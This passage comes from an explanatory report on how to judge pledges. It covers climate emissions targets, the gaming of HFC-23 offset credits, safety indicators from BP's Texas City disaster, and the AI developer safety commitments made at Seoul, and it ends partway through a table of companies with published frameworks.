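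The number of policies in the database rose steadily in all four sectors from 1998 to 2022. Global emissions also rose, but their average growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of UNEP's latest annual Emissions Gap Report. Effective policies should slow emissions growth, but the slowdown is weak evidence by itself that they did, because solar and wind power also spread faster than forecasters had expected, and policies explain only part of that.

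Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction, so they may not have fallen. UNEP's summary, republished on a blog as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), attributes the apparent drop to lower emissions from land use, partly because 2025 had fewer wildfires than the exceptional 2024. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the main target of climate policy, continued to rise. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

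UNEP compares the pledges with a scenario in which warming passes 1.5°C, peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100:

| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for this scenario | 18% lower | 45% lower |
| If countries fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% lower | 11–15% lower |

The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes if countries also deliver the parts of their pledges that depend on foreign support. It would have been 25 billion when measured against the scenario in the previous year's report, which assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020. The number is smaller because UNEP replaced that scenario with one in which the cuts start in 2025 and which allows more warming along the way, not because countries have caught up.

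Warming this century would reach 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges and continue with similar efforts, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) by IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the UN report. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put the figure for delivered pledges at 2.3–2.5°C. New pledges made a negligible difference to the projection, and IIASA attributes the increase to revised estimates of past emissions and changes in participation in the Paris Agreement, which the United States has left.

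These figures help explain how 50 of 79 parties could move nearer to their targets while the world remained far from its own. In a thread about the 2026 report, Rogelj (2026), one of its lead authors, wrote that countries on track for their pledges typically have targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. Such a country can meet its pledge without any new policy.

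### What a count of policies predicts

A long list of climate policies is a sign that a government is active, and there is decent evidence that such policies, on the whole, keep emissions lower than they would otherwise be. Many policies also worked better in combination, so a country with several in each sector is more likely to see a large fall in emissions than a country with one.

Nobody can convert the number of policies into tonnes of emissions avoided. Stechemesser and colleagues did not test whether countries with more policies cut their emissions more, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret. A government may adopt many policies because its emissions are rising, in which case more policies would go with rising emissions even if every policy helped.

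The count also gives every policy the same weight. Suppose one government has introduced twenty energy labels for appliances, and another has introduced a carbon tax and a closing date for its coal plants. The first has ten times as many policies, but the second is more likely to cut emissions substantially. To judge either list, a reader would need to know which sectors the policies cover, how strict they are and whether any raise the price of polluting. Emissions could still rise under strict policies if the economy grew fast enough.

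## How can a climate progress report mislead?

A climate report can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. A misleading figure may result from gaming, an honest mistake, or rules that allow a flattering number. These are hard to tell apart from outside because the figure looks the same in each case. Most of the practices described below are within the rules. The best-documented case of gaming involves chemical factories that earned money by destroying a waste gas.

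### Long lists of policies

The number of policies is the easiest figure to inflate. Of the 4,816 policies and measures in the first transparency reports, about 530 were only planned. The "economic instruments" range from cap-and-trade programmes, which can limit the emissions of whole industries, to funding for pilot projects on farms, but each can count as one entry. Some entries are also much older than the Paris pledges, such as New Zealand's emissions trading scheme, which dates from 2008.

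None of this breaks the rules, and an old policy may still be cutting emissions. The list misleads when a minister quotes its total as a measure of new effort, or splits one programme into a grant, an advice line and a training course to fill three rows. The UNFCCC's synthesis of the reports does not identify any government that padded its list on purpose.

A policy's name can also make it sound stricter than it is. Colombia has had a carbon tax since 2016, but companies can avoid half of it with certified offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. The tax's effect depends partly on whether those cuts are real.

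### Indicators that were improving anyway

Suppose a country's emissions per unit of economic output have been falling by 1.5% a year because its economy is moving from heavy industry to services. If the government pledges to cut this ratio by 14% over ten years, it can keep its promise without doing anything.

Three parties in the synthesis each had a single target of this type. All three moved closer to their targets, and one had already passed its target. That country may have made rapid progress or chosen an easy target, and the progress table doesn't show which.

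The rules allow this choice of indicator and bar the expert reviewers from questioning it. The government may have an innocent reason for it, such as having good data on energy use but poor data on farming. The best test is whether the indicator improved faster after the pledge than before it. But developing countries that need flexibility can report emissions only for the pledge's reference year and the years from 2020 onwards, which may be too few to show the trend before the pledge.

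### Baselines set too high

If a pledge is measured against projected emissions, a government can make the target easier to meet by setting the projection high. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes today, pledges to be 20% below its projected emissions in ten years, and then emits 115 million tonnes in the target year. It has met its pledge if the projection was 150 million tonnes, but missed it if the projection was 130 million.

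| | If it projected 150 | If it projected 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 20% below the projection | 120 | 104 |
| Actual emissions | 115 | 115 |
| Change from today | 15% higher | 15% higher |
| Result | Target met | Target missed |

The country does the same thing in both columns, but it succeeds only if its original projection was at least 144 million tonnes.

The higher projection may be honest. Emissions reach 150 if they grow by about 4.1% a year for ten years, and 130 if they grow by about 2.7%. Competent forecasters could easily disagree by that much about a fast-growing economy. To show that a government had deliberately inflated the baseline, a critic would need further evidence, such as a much lower growth forecast that its finance ministry was using at the time.

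UNFCCC's results differ a lot between types of target:

| Type of target | Parties | Moved nearer | Need additional efforts | Mixed | Could not be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below a projected baseline | 28 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Below a past year's emissions | 23 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Several targets at once | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed level of emissions | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Emissions per unit of output | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
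| Emissions budget for a period | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net zero | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions, or side benefits of other plans | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the countries with baseline targets that the secretariat could assess were making progress. It could also assess 22 countries whose targets are set against a past year, and 7 of them needed to make additional efforts.

This is partly because the test is easier. The projection usually leaves out most or all climate policies, so almost any effective policy would put a country below it, even if its emissions were rising. The pandemic probably helped as well, since forecasts made before 2020 could not have allowed for it. "Progress" therefore means something weaker for these countries, though the results don't show that they inflated their baselines.

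Baseline targets also accounted for nine of the eleven cases that the secretariat could not assess because data were missing or limited. If a government hasn't published its projection in full, readers have nothing to compare its emissions with.

### Forests and land

Soils and forests both absorb and release carbon, and countries can count this in several ways. This matters for most pledges because 60 of the 79 parties either counted land towards their targets or had a target for land itself, such as a larger forest area. For the 81 parties with long enough records, emissions rose 15.6% from 2005 to 2021 without land and 12.6% with it. Over that period, the net carbon their land absorbed each year grew from 1.87 to 3.05 billion tonnes.

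The UNFCCC attributes this growth to less land clearing, larger forests, fewer fires and government plans to control fires and deforestation. A government can fairly take credit for some of these. But a year may have few fires simply because it was wet, and wet weather can also make a country's results look worse. Between 2020 and 2021, net absorption fell by 9.2%, partly because soil carbon decayed faster in wetter conditions.

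The main dispute is over how much of the carbon dioxide absorbed by its land a country should be able to claim. In their inventories, countries generally count all emissions and absorption on land they class as managed. Some of that absorption happens because extra carbon dioxide in the air makes trees grow faster, rather than because of forest policy. Global carbon models usually treat this extra growth as a natural response, so they attribute less absorption to people than the inventories do. Neither method is wrong, but a country that subtracts the extra growth from its fossil fuel emissions will look closer to net zero than its own actions have brought it. It can also claim more absorption by classing more remote forest as managed.

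A comparison can also mislead if it includes land in only one of the two years. For example, a country might emit 100 million tonnes from fuel and industry in both years, while its forests absorb 10 million in both. If the government leaves the forests out of the reference year but includes them in the latest year, it can report a fall from 100 million tonnes to 90 million, even though neither its emissions nor the amount its forests absorb has changed.

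### The factories that made more waste gas

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that warms the planet about 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a chemical used in air conditioners, refrigeration, insulating foam and some plastics. They typically produce 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, depending partly on how carefully they run the process.

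Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that came before the Paris Agreement, factories in developing countries could use the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) to earn credits for burning this gas instead of releasing it. They sold the credits to governments and companies in richer countries. Each credit allowed the buyer to emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The credits for destroying HFC-23 were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits, while the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, even the smallest of the twelve projects studied would have brought in about $21 million a year before tax. China, which had most of the factories, taxed this revenue at 65%,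 and all the eligible factories still joined.

Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, gave factories a reason to produce more of it. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. Running the process carefully produces 150 tonnes of HFC-23, and running it carelessly produces 300. The factory burns all of the gas either way, so almost none reaches the air. But running the process carelessly earns the factory about 3.5 million credits instead of 1.8 million, and whoever buys the extra credits can emit that much more carbon dioxide. The factory's report of how much gas it destroyed would be accurate, but the baseline would be false because half the gas would not have existed without the credits.

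The CDM's regulators had foreseen part of this problem. For most projects, they capped the credits using the factory's highest past output of HCFC-22 and its lowest past rate of HFC-23, and they never allowed a rate above 3%. They also excluded newer factories. But they announced the programme in 2003 and used data up to 2004 to set the caps, so a factory had time to raise its output before the data period ended. Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found evidence of factories doing this.

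Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used the projects' own data and found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The amount of HCFC-22 they made also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules, and some factories sharply cut or stopped production once they had reached their crediting limit. Market demand is unlikely to have followed the rules so closely, though it could explain an occasional coincidence. Schneider concluded that part of the claimed reductions may not have been real.

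The evidence from Russia is stronger. Russian factories took part in Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. In a 2015 study, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another very potent greenhouse gas. Three large projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased production of the gases to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* identified one of the plants as KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region. Schneider estimated that Russian plants had issued 28 to 33 million excess credits since 2011.

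The operators removed the limits first and produced more gas afterwards, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, attributes this to weak oversight. The researchers recommended international oversight for any future scheme.

News stories about the Russian plants often mentioned a much larger figure, 600 million tonnes. This comes from a parallel study of all of Joint Implementation by SEI, an environmental research institute. It is an estimate of all the credits that may not represent real cuts, including those for projects that would have gone ahead without the scheme. Factories making extra gas account for only a small part of it.

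### Did the credits do more harm than good?

Although CDM factories gamed the rules, the scheme may not have raised emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues compared the credits that twelve projects in China and Mexico received between 2006 and 2013 with an estimate of the emissions they avoided. Some credits did not represent real cuts, but the factories also destroyed a lot of gas for which they received no credits, because regulators had held each factory's baseline constant while demand for HCFC-22 was growing and had used its lowest past rate of HFC-23. The over-crediting and under-crediting nearly cancelled out, so the projects had little net effect on emissions.

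This seriously challenges the idea that the scheme was simply a fraud, but it depends on a projection. The researchers used three scenarios for developing countries to estimate what the factories would have emitted without credits. Total HFC-23 emissions from 2002 to 2013 ranged from 84,000 tonnes in the lowest scenario to 145,000 in the highest. The disputed baseline is therefore being judged against another baseline, though the people who chose this one had no credits to sell.

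As a remedy, Schneider proposed a stricter benchmark, so that factories would earn credits for only part of the gas they destroyed. Calel (2011) argued in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider, that better baselines would not be enough, because once a factory is running, regulators must either give it credits or let it release the gas. They will prefer to give it credits even if they know the factory exists only because of the scheme, and the owner can count on this. Calel therefore favoured another of Schneider's suggestions, paying for the destruction directly from an international fund.

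Regulators were tougher than this argument predicts. They had already shut newer factories out of the CDM, and they later cut the default rate of HFC-23 from 3% to 1%. From December 2012, New Zealand also barred companies in its emissions trading scheme from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

### Common methods and corrected records

Inventory rules now limit several of these tricks. Every country has to use methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A country can use its own method instead if it explains the method and stays consistent with the IPCC's guidelines. The UNFCCC's reporting rules also require countries to use the same approach for every year. Together with the duty to recalculate past years, this stops a government from creating an apparent fall in emissions by applying a more favourable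 formula to the latest year alone.

Countries must estimate the uncertainty in their figures, though developing countries that lack the data can describe the uncertainty in words instead. If a number is missing, they enter a code such as "NE" for "not estimated" or "C" for "confidential", so that readers don't mistake an unmeasured source for one with zero emissions.

These rules constrain the calculation more than they constrain the input data. If a factory reports burning 99% of its waste gas even though its incinerator was often broken, the government can apply the correct formula and still get the wrong answer.

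### Checking the reports against the air

For some gases, scientists can check total reported emissions without relying on factories or governments. A network of remote stations measures how much HFC-23 is in the atmosphere. The gas breaks down very slowly, so the yearly increase shows roughly how much the world emitted that year.

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, found that emissions measured in the air agreed well with reported emissions from 1995 to 2014. A gap opened in 2015, when a few developing countries began to report that they were destroying much more of the gas. Yet measured annual emissions were about 4,000 tonnes higher in 2023 than in 2014.

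In 2016, countries added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment requires them to destroy the gas HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production, but only "to the extent practicable". Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that the treaty doesn't define this phrase or set targets. Incinerators can destroy 99% or more of the gas, but a country that destroys less may still be able to say that it complies.

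The latest figures come from *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the treaty's technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. For 2024, countries reported 1,003 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions from making HCFC-22 and similar chemicals. Adding the panel's estimates for all other known industrial sources and uses gives about 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The atmospheric measurements imply 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. The difference has roughly the same warming effect as 155 to 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

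Stations downwind of industrial regions can show where some of it comes from. Montzka and colleagues give these figures for 2023:

| Region | Measured, tonnes | Reported, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 | 900 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 | Under 10 |
| North-western Europe | 150 | 20 (for 2022) |
| Western Japan | 100 | Under 10 (all of Japan) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the global gap between measured and reported HFC-23 emissions. In September 2026 Xu Bijiu, a Chinese vice-minister, said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years, according to *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction* (张, 2026), on a Chinese state news site. The measurements suggest that China emits more than it reports, but they don't show that the destruction is invented. Factories worldwide reported destroying or reusing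 about 23,000 tonnes in 2023. Even if the whole gap were gas that factories had falsely reported as destroyed or reused, they would still have destroyed or reused nearly half of those 23,000 tonnes.

The measurements also don't prove that anyone gamed the reports. Factories may have destroyed less than they said, but the gap could also come from an unidentified source, or from a known source that emits more than people think. Australia reported about twice as much as the measurements imply, whereas a country trying to look good would report too little. Its error was probably honest, and some of the errors in the other direction may be too.

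Large parts of the world also lack the necessary stations. India, Russia, Mexico, Argentina and the United States have no recent regional measurements, and the regions that scientists can measure account for only 43% of global HFC-23 emissions. Carbon dioxide is much harder to check this way because plants and oceans absorb and release so much of it that a country's fossil fuel emissions are difficult to pick out.

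Factories made extra HFC-23 to earn credits for incinerating it. Air measurements would not have exposed this, because reported emissions still matched the measurements from monitoring stations. Schneider found the problem in the projects' own production records.

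## When should a pledge be judged by actions, and when by outcomes?

The Kyoto Protocol bound 37 countries and the European Union to an outcome. From 2008 to 2012, they had to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level, and each had its own target. Some critics wanted governments to commit to policies instead.

### Promising what a government controls

In *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2002), the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that NATO's members had made promises about their own actions. They agreed to raise and train troops, buy equipment and station both where the alliance needed them, and their allies could see whether they had done so. The purpose was to deter the Soviet bloc from attacking, but Schelling wrote in a 2005 article with the same title that nobody could measure how much the Dutch or the Norwegians added to that deterrence. The allies therefore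 counted troops and weapons. Members of the World Trade Organization also promise actions, such as limiting tariffs and subsidies, rather than a particular level of imports.

Anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a carbon tax the day after it votes. Schelling argued that when countries set emissions targets ten or fifteen years ahead, nobody can tell which of them are on course until shortly before the deadline. The governments themselves don't know which policies will be enough. The energy crisis of the 1970s, for instance, ended too soon to show how much less fuel drivers use when prices stay high for many years. At Kyoto the United States agreed to cut emissions 25 to 30% below the level then projected for 2010. Three years later, Schelling found no evidence that the government had planned how to do so.

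Regular reporting has made it easier to see who is on course to meet their pledges, as the EU's figures for 2022 show. But governments still know little about what their policies achieve, and the first transparency reports didn't estimate the effects of most policies.

The American political scientist David Victor makes a similar case, according to a book review in E-International Relations. He argues that leaders can credibly promise policies but not a particular level of emissions over the next few years, because emissions depend on fuel prices, trade and economic growth. Victor also thinks that numerical targets invite grandstanding. In a paper on what should follow the Paris Agreement, Charles Sabel and Victor called for better ways to review which policies work. So even if governments promise only actions, someone must still measure outcomes to learn which actions are worth promising.

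In NATO's "burden-sharing exercise" of 1951–52, senior officials spent months questioning one another's plans and defending their own. They had no formula and no penalties beyond diplomatic argument, yet Schelling reports that NATO's members generally kept their commitments. American aid helped, because it gave them a reason to agree. Climate negotiators have no such sponsor, and the Paris Agreement's expert reviewers are not allowed to question whether a country is doing enough, as NATO's officials routinely did. A promise of action is easy to check, but without that kind of questioning a government can choose an action that is too weak to matter.

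### Leaving the method open

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces rules about outcomes back at least to Hammurabi's Code. Under the code, a Babylonian builder faced the death penalty if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, but the code did not tell him how thick to make the walls. The main attraction of rules about outcomes is that the people who have to meet the goal can choose how.

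A company usually understands its own operations better than a regulator does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that a factory required to install a particular filter may come to rely on it, when it could have changed its process to use less of the toxic chemical. If the law limits the pollution instead, the factory can choose the cheaper method or invent a new one.

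Judging outcomes avoids rewarding effort that achieves nothing. A government that promised only to give grants for heat pumps can keep its promise by continuing to pay them, even if it learns that most recipients would have bought a heat pump anyway. If it had promised to cut emissions from heating, it would have a reason to spend the money on something more effective.

The drawback is that luck counts as much as effort. Russia's economy had slumped since 1990, the baseline year for cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, so Russia was likely to meet its target without restricting emissions. It could also sell the unused part of its allowance, which commentators called "hot air", to countries struggling to meet their targets.

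### What international law requires

Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A courier who guarantees to deliver a parcel by noon has an obligation of result, and breaks it if the parcel arrives at one o'clock. A doctor usually has an obligation of conduct, and meets it by treating the patient competently, even if the patient dies.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this distinction to climate change in an advisory opinion. It found that preparing, submitting and maintaining a climate pledge under the Paris Agreement is an obligation of result, so a country that submits no pledge is in breach. Pursuing measures at home to fulfil the pledge is an obligation of conduct, which requires countries to make their best efforts but not to guarantee success.

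The legal terms don't match what evaluators mean by "outcome" and "action". In law, submitting a pledge counts as a "result", even though it is something the government does itself and cuts no emissions. Kyoto's targets required an outcome, and the Court said that missing a target may breach international law.

The Court said that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" does not satisfy developed countries' older duty to adopt climate policies, because the policies must be able to achieve the goal. Under the Paris Agreement, it said, measures must be "reasonably capable" of fulfilling the pledge. It called the standard of care "stringent", though what the standard requires of a country depends partly on the country's means. A government that passed and enforced serious measures has complied even if an unexpected economic boom pushed its emissions over the target. By the same reasoning, a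 government that did nothing and met its target because of a recession has presumably broken its duty.

Judging actions this way is demanding, because somebody has to decide whether the policies could have worked. The treaty's expert reviewers are not allowed to make that judgement, but a court could. The Court also held that each pledge must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and that all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so countries cannot pledge whatever they like. The second requirement is hard to apply to any one country, since each can blame the others for the shortfall. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases against governments.

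### Rules about technology, performance and management

Regulators of companies have a further option, which is to require a plan. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in:

| Type of rule | Stage | Example | Suits cases where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Acting | Every plant must fit a certain filter | Companies are alike and their technology changes slowly |
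| Performance-based | Output | Pollution must stay below a limit | The regulator can measure the output cheaply |
| Management-based | Planning | Each plant must analyse its hazards and plan how to control them | Companies differ and the output is hard to measure |

Carbon dioxide suits performance-based rules because a regulator can calculate emissions from the fuel burned, without a detector on every chimney. The risk of food poisoning is harder to measure. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", but microbes are difficult to detect that way. Since 1996, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to find the points in their process where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it, and correct the process when it exceeds a limit. Each company chooses its own limits and methods.

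A plan does no good if nobody follows it. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. But the law does not require companies to carry out their plans, and the public cannot see them. By contrast, meat inspectors can read a company's records and take samples, and a company that ships contaminated food has broken the rules even if its plan looked good.

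The safety frameworks that AI developers promised in Seoul resemble management-based rules, except that no regulator imposed them. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, such frameworks are a sensible place to start, because the harm is hard to measure and the technology changes quickly. But each framework needs to be checked for whether it is any good and whether the company follows it, just as a meat processor's plan does.

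### When only part of the job can be measured

Even an accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic argument, using the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

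In a simple version of the model, a worker splits effort between two tasks. The employer pays a bonus for each unit of effort it can measure, at a rate that can differ between the tasks. The worker's tiredness depends only on total effort. If the first task has the higher rate, moving effort to it from the second earns the worker more and is no more tiring, so a worker who cares only about pay puts all their effort into the first task. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, it pays no bonus for that task, and even a small bonus for the first is enough to make the worker neglect the second.

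Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. If people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage. Another remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and give someone else the rest.

This can happen without cheating. The model's teachers are honest, unlike a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 gaming a state test by giving pupils the answers. The pupils in the model really do get better at what the test covers. In this respect the problem differs from Goodhart's law, under which the measure itself stops being a good guide.

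Judging a pledge by either actions or outcomes can draw effort away from whatever isn't counted. If a ministry gets credit for every climate law it passes and none for enforcing them, it has a reason to move its inspectors to drafting laws. The same can happen when an outcome is too narrow. A government judged only on its carbon dioxide emissions may neglect methane, which is harder to measure because much of it comes from cattle, landfills and leaks.

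### The refinery with improving injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, recommended an independent review. BP set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

Refineries have to prevent two very different kinds of accident. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers, while process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that before the Texas City accident BP, like other companies, had mistakenly used injury rates as its main measure of process safety at its American refineries. Those rates had improved a lot, which gave the company a "false sense of confidence".

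The injury rate was a real outcome that BP had improved, but it was a poor proxy for the risk of an explosion. Better handrails, for example, prevent falls but don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. BP emphasised the kind of safety it could count, which looks like what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but this doesn't prove that injury targets drew money or staff away from process safety. The panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources to save money, and it put much of the blame on poor understanding and weak leadership.

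### Leading and lagging indicators

According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the agency urged BP to make sure its senior executives used both "leading and lagging" indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks and fires. Leading indicators show the state of the protections before anything goes wrong, for example by counting overdue inspections or alarms that fail when staff test them.

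In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade body, published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The top two count releases of dangerous material, with the more serious ones in the first tier. The third covers events similar to near misses, such as occasions when a safety system had to activate. The fourth covers routine work, such as inspections and training. Most fourth-tier indicators track actions. The first two tiers track outcomes that are less severe than a disaster and much more common, so a company that has never had a major explosion can still count its leaks.

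These figures are useful only if managers act on them. From 2001 to 2003, BP increased its monitoring of overdue inspections and leaks, but the panel concluded that the company "did not understand or accept" what its process safety data meant. Staff also combined the figures as they passed them up the company, so senior managers did not see separate results for each refinery and could miss a plant with many overdue inspections if the average was good.

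The panel also thought that BP's system probably led staff to report too few incidents and near misses. Underreporting makes a near-miss count hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that the plant has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to report. A company that punishes managers for a high count will probably get a lower one, even if the plant is no safer.

BP's internal safety audits had a similar weakness. They mostly checked that the management systems required by law were in place, and the panel saw no sign that BP used the audits to find out whether those systems were making the refineries safer.

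### What ten years without a disaster show

The Baker panel warned that a long period without an accident doesn't necessarily mean a plant is safe. It may even make the plant more dangerous, because "people can forget to be afraid".

Suppose a refinery has the same probability *p* of a disaster every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next. The probability of getting through ten years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)¹⁰:

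| Yearly probability of a disaster | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 26% | 5% |

Statisticians conventionally rule out a yearly disaster probability *p* at 95% confidence if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%. A refinery with a 10% chance of blowing up each year would be very dangerous, yet about a third of such refineries would go ten years without an explosion.

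It would take about 300 years without a disaster at a single refinery to rule out a yearly probability of disaster above 1%. Thirty refineries could provide the same evidence in ten years, but only if they all had the same risk. Process safety was taken much more seriously at some of BP's five American refineries than at others.

A clean record is also a bad basis for rewards. Suppose careful maintenance halves a refinery's yearly probability of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. A careful refinery then has a 90% chance of ten clean years, compared with 82% for a careless one. A regulator who paid a bonus for ten clean years would pay careless refineries almost as often as careful ones, and the careless ones would save the cost of the maintenance.

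All of this assumes that the risk stays constant. If pipes are corroding and experienced staff are leaving, records from the early years are little help in predicting the next one. The assumption is even weaker for AI developers, who replace their models far more often than oil companies replace refineries, so ten years of records would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

### When outcomes are the better test

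Outcomes are the better basis for judging a pledge when people can observe them, when the party that made the pledge largely controls them, when they appear soon, and when they occur often enough to count. Few outcomes meet all four conditions:

| Outcome | Observable? | Under the party's control? | Appears soon? | Frequent enough to count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to refinery workers | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |
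| A country's carbon dioxide emissions | Yes, from fuel records | Partly | Within years for some policies, decades for others | Yes |
| Explosions at one refinery | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Catastrophic misuse of an AI model | Partly, since the model's role may be unclear | Partly | Unknown | No |

BP was right to judge personal safety by its injury rate. Its mistake was using the same rate to judge the risk of explosions. A country's emissions are a fair test of its pledge over ten or fifteen years, because booms and recessions have time to even out, though a collapse like Russia's can still distort the result. Over two years, the country's policies are usually better evidence, as long as someone checks whether they are strong enough to meet the pledge.

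Anyone judging a pledge to prevent explosions or catastrophic misuse has to look at the precautions taken and at smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Waiting for the outcome is unacceptable, and it isn't a useful test. The precautions should meet the standard the International Court of Justice applied to climate policies, which is that they be reasonably capable of achieving their purpose.

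## What do AI developers promise and report now?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit contain eight numbered promises under three headings that the document calls "outcomes". All eight are about what a company will do, and none sets a maximum level of risk or harm.

| Heading | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | To assess its models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it will choose safeguards, plan what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep improving at all of this |
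| 2. Being accountable | To keep the first five promises, and give people the responsibility and resources to do so |
| 3. Being transparent | To tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, and explain what part outsiders play, if any |

The promise about thresholds comes closest to committing companies to an outcome. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a company agrees to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguards can keep the risk below that point, the company agrees not to develop or deploy the model. But each company chooses its own threshold, which it can define by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough.

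Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives useful help to a trained biologist trying to make a pathogen, and another sets it at a model that could guide a complete beginner through the whole process. If both build models that can help the biologist but not the beginner, the first company has to add safeguards before release to keep its promise, while the second can keep its promise without adding any.

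The commitments put some limits on this choice. Companies should take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would be intolerable. It should also be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, so outsiders should be able to tell what a breach would look like.

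The Paris Agreement also lets countries write their own pledges, but it requires emissions inventories, common tables and expert reviews, which have no equivalent in the Seoul commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies, though it should still share more with governments. It can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

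A separate paragraph lists more actions that the companies promise to take, called "best practices". These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Companies also promise to reward outsiders who find flaws and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

### Who has published a safety framework

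Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) later joined the sixteen that signed in Seoul. The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed where the twenty companies stood early that year:

| Status | Companies |
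|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
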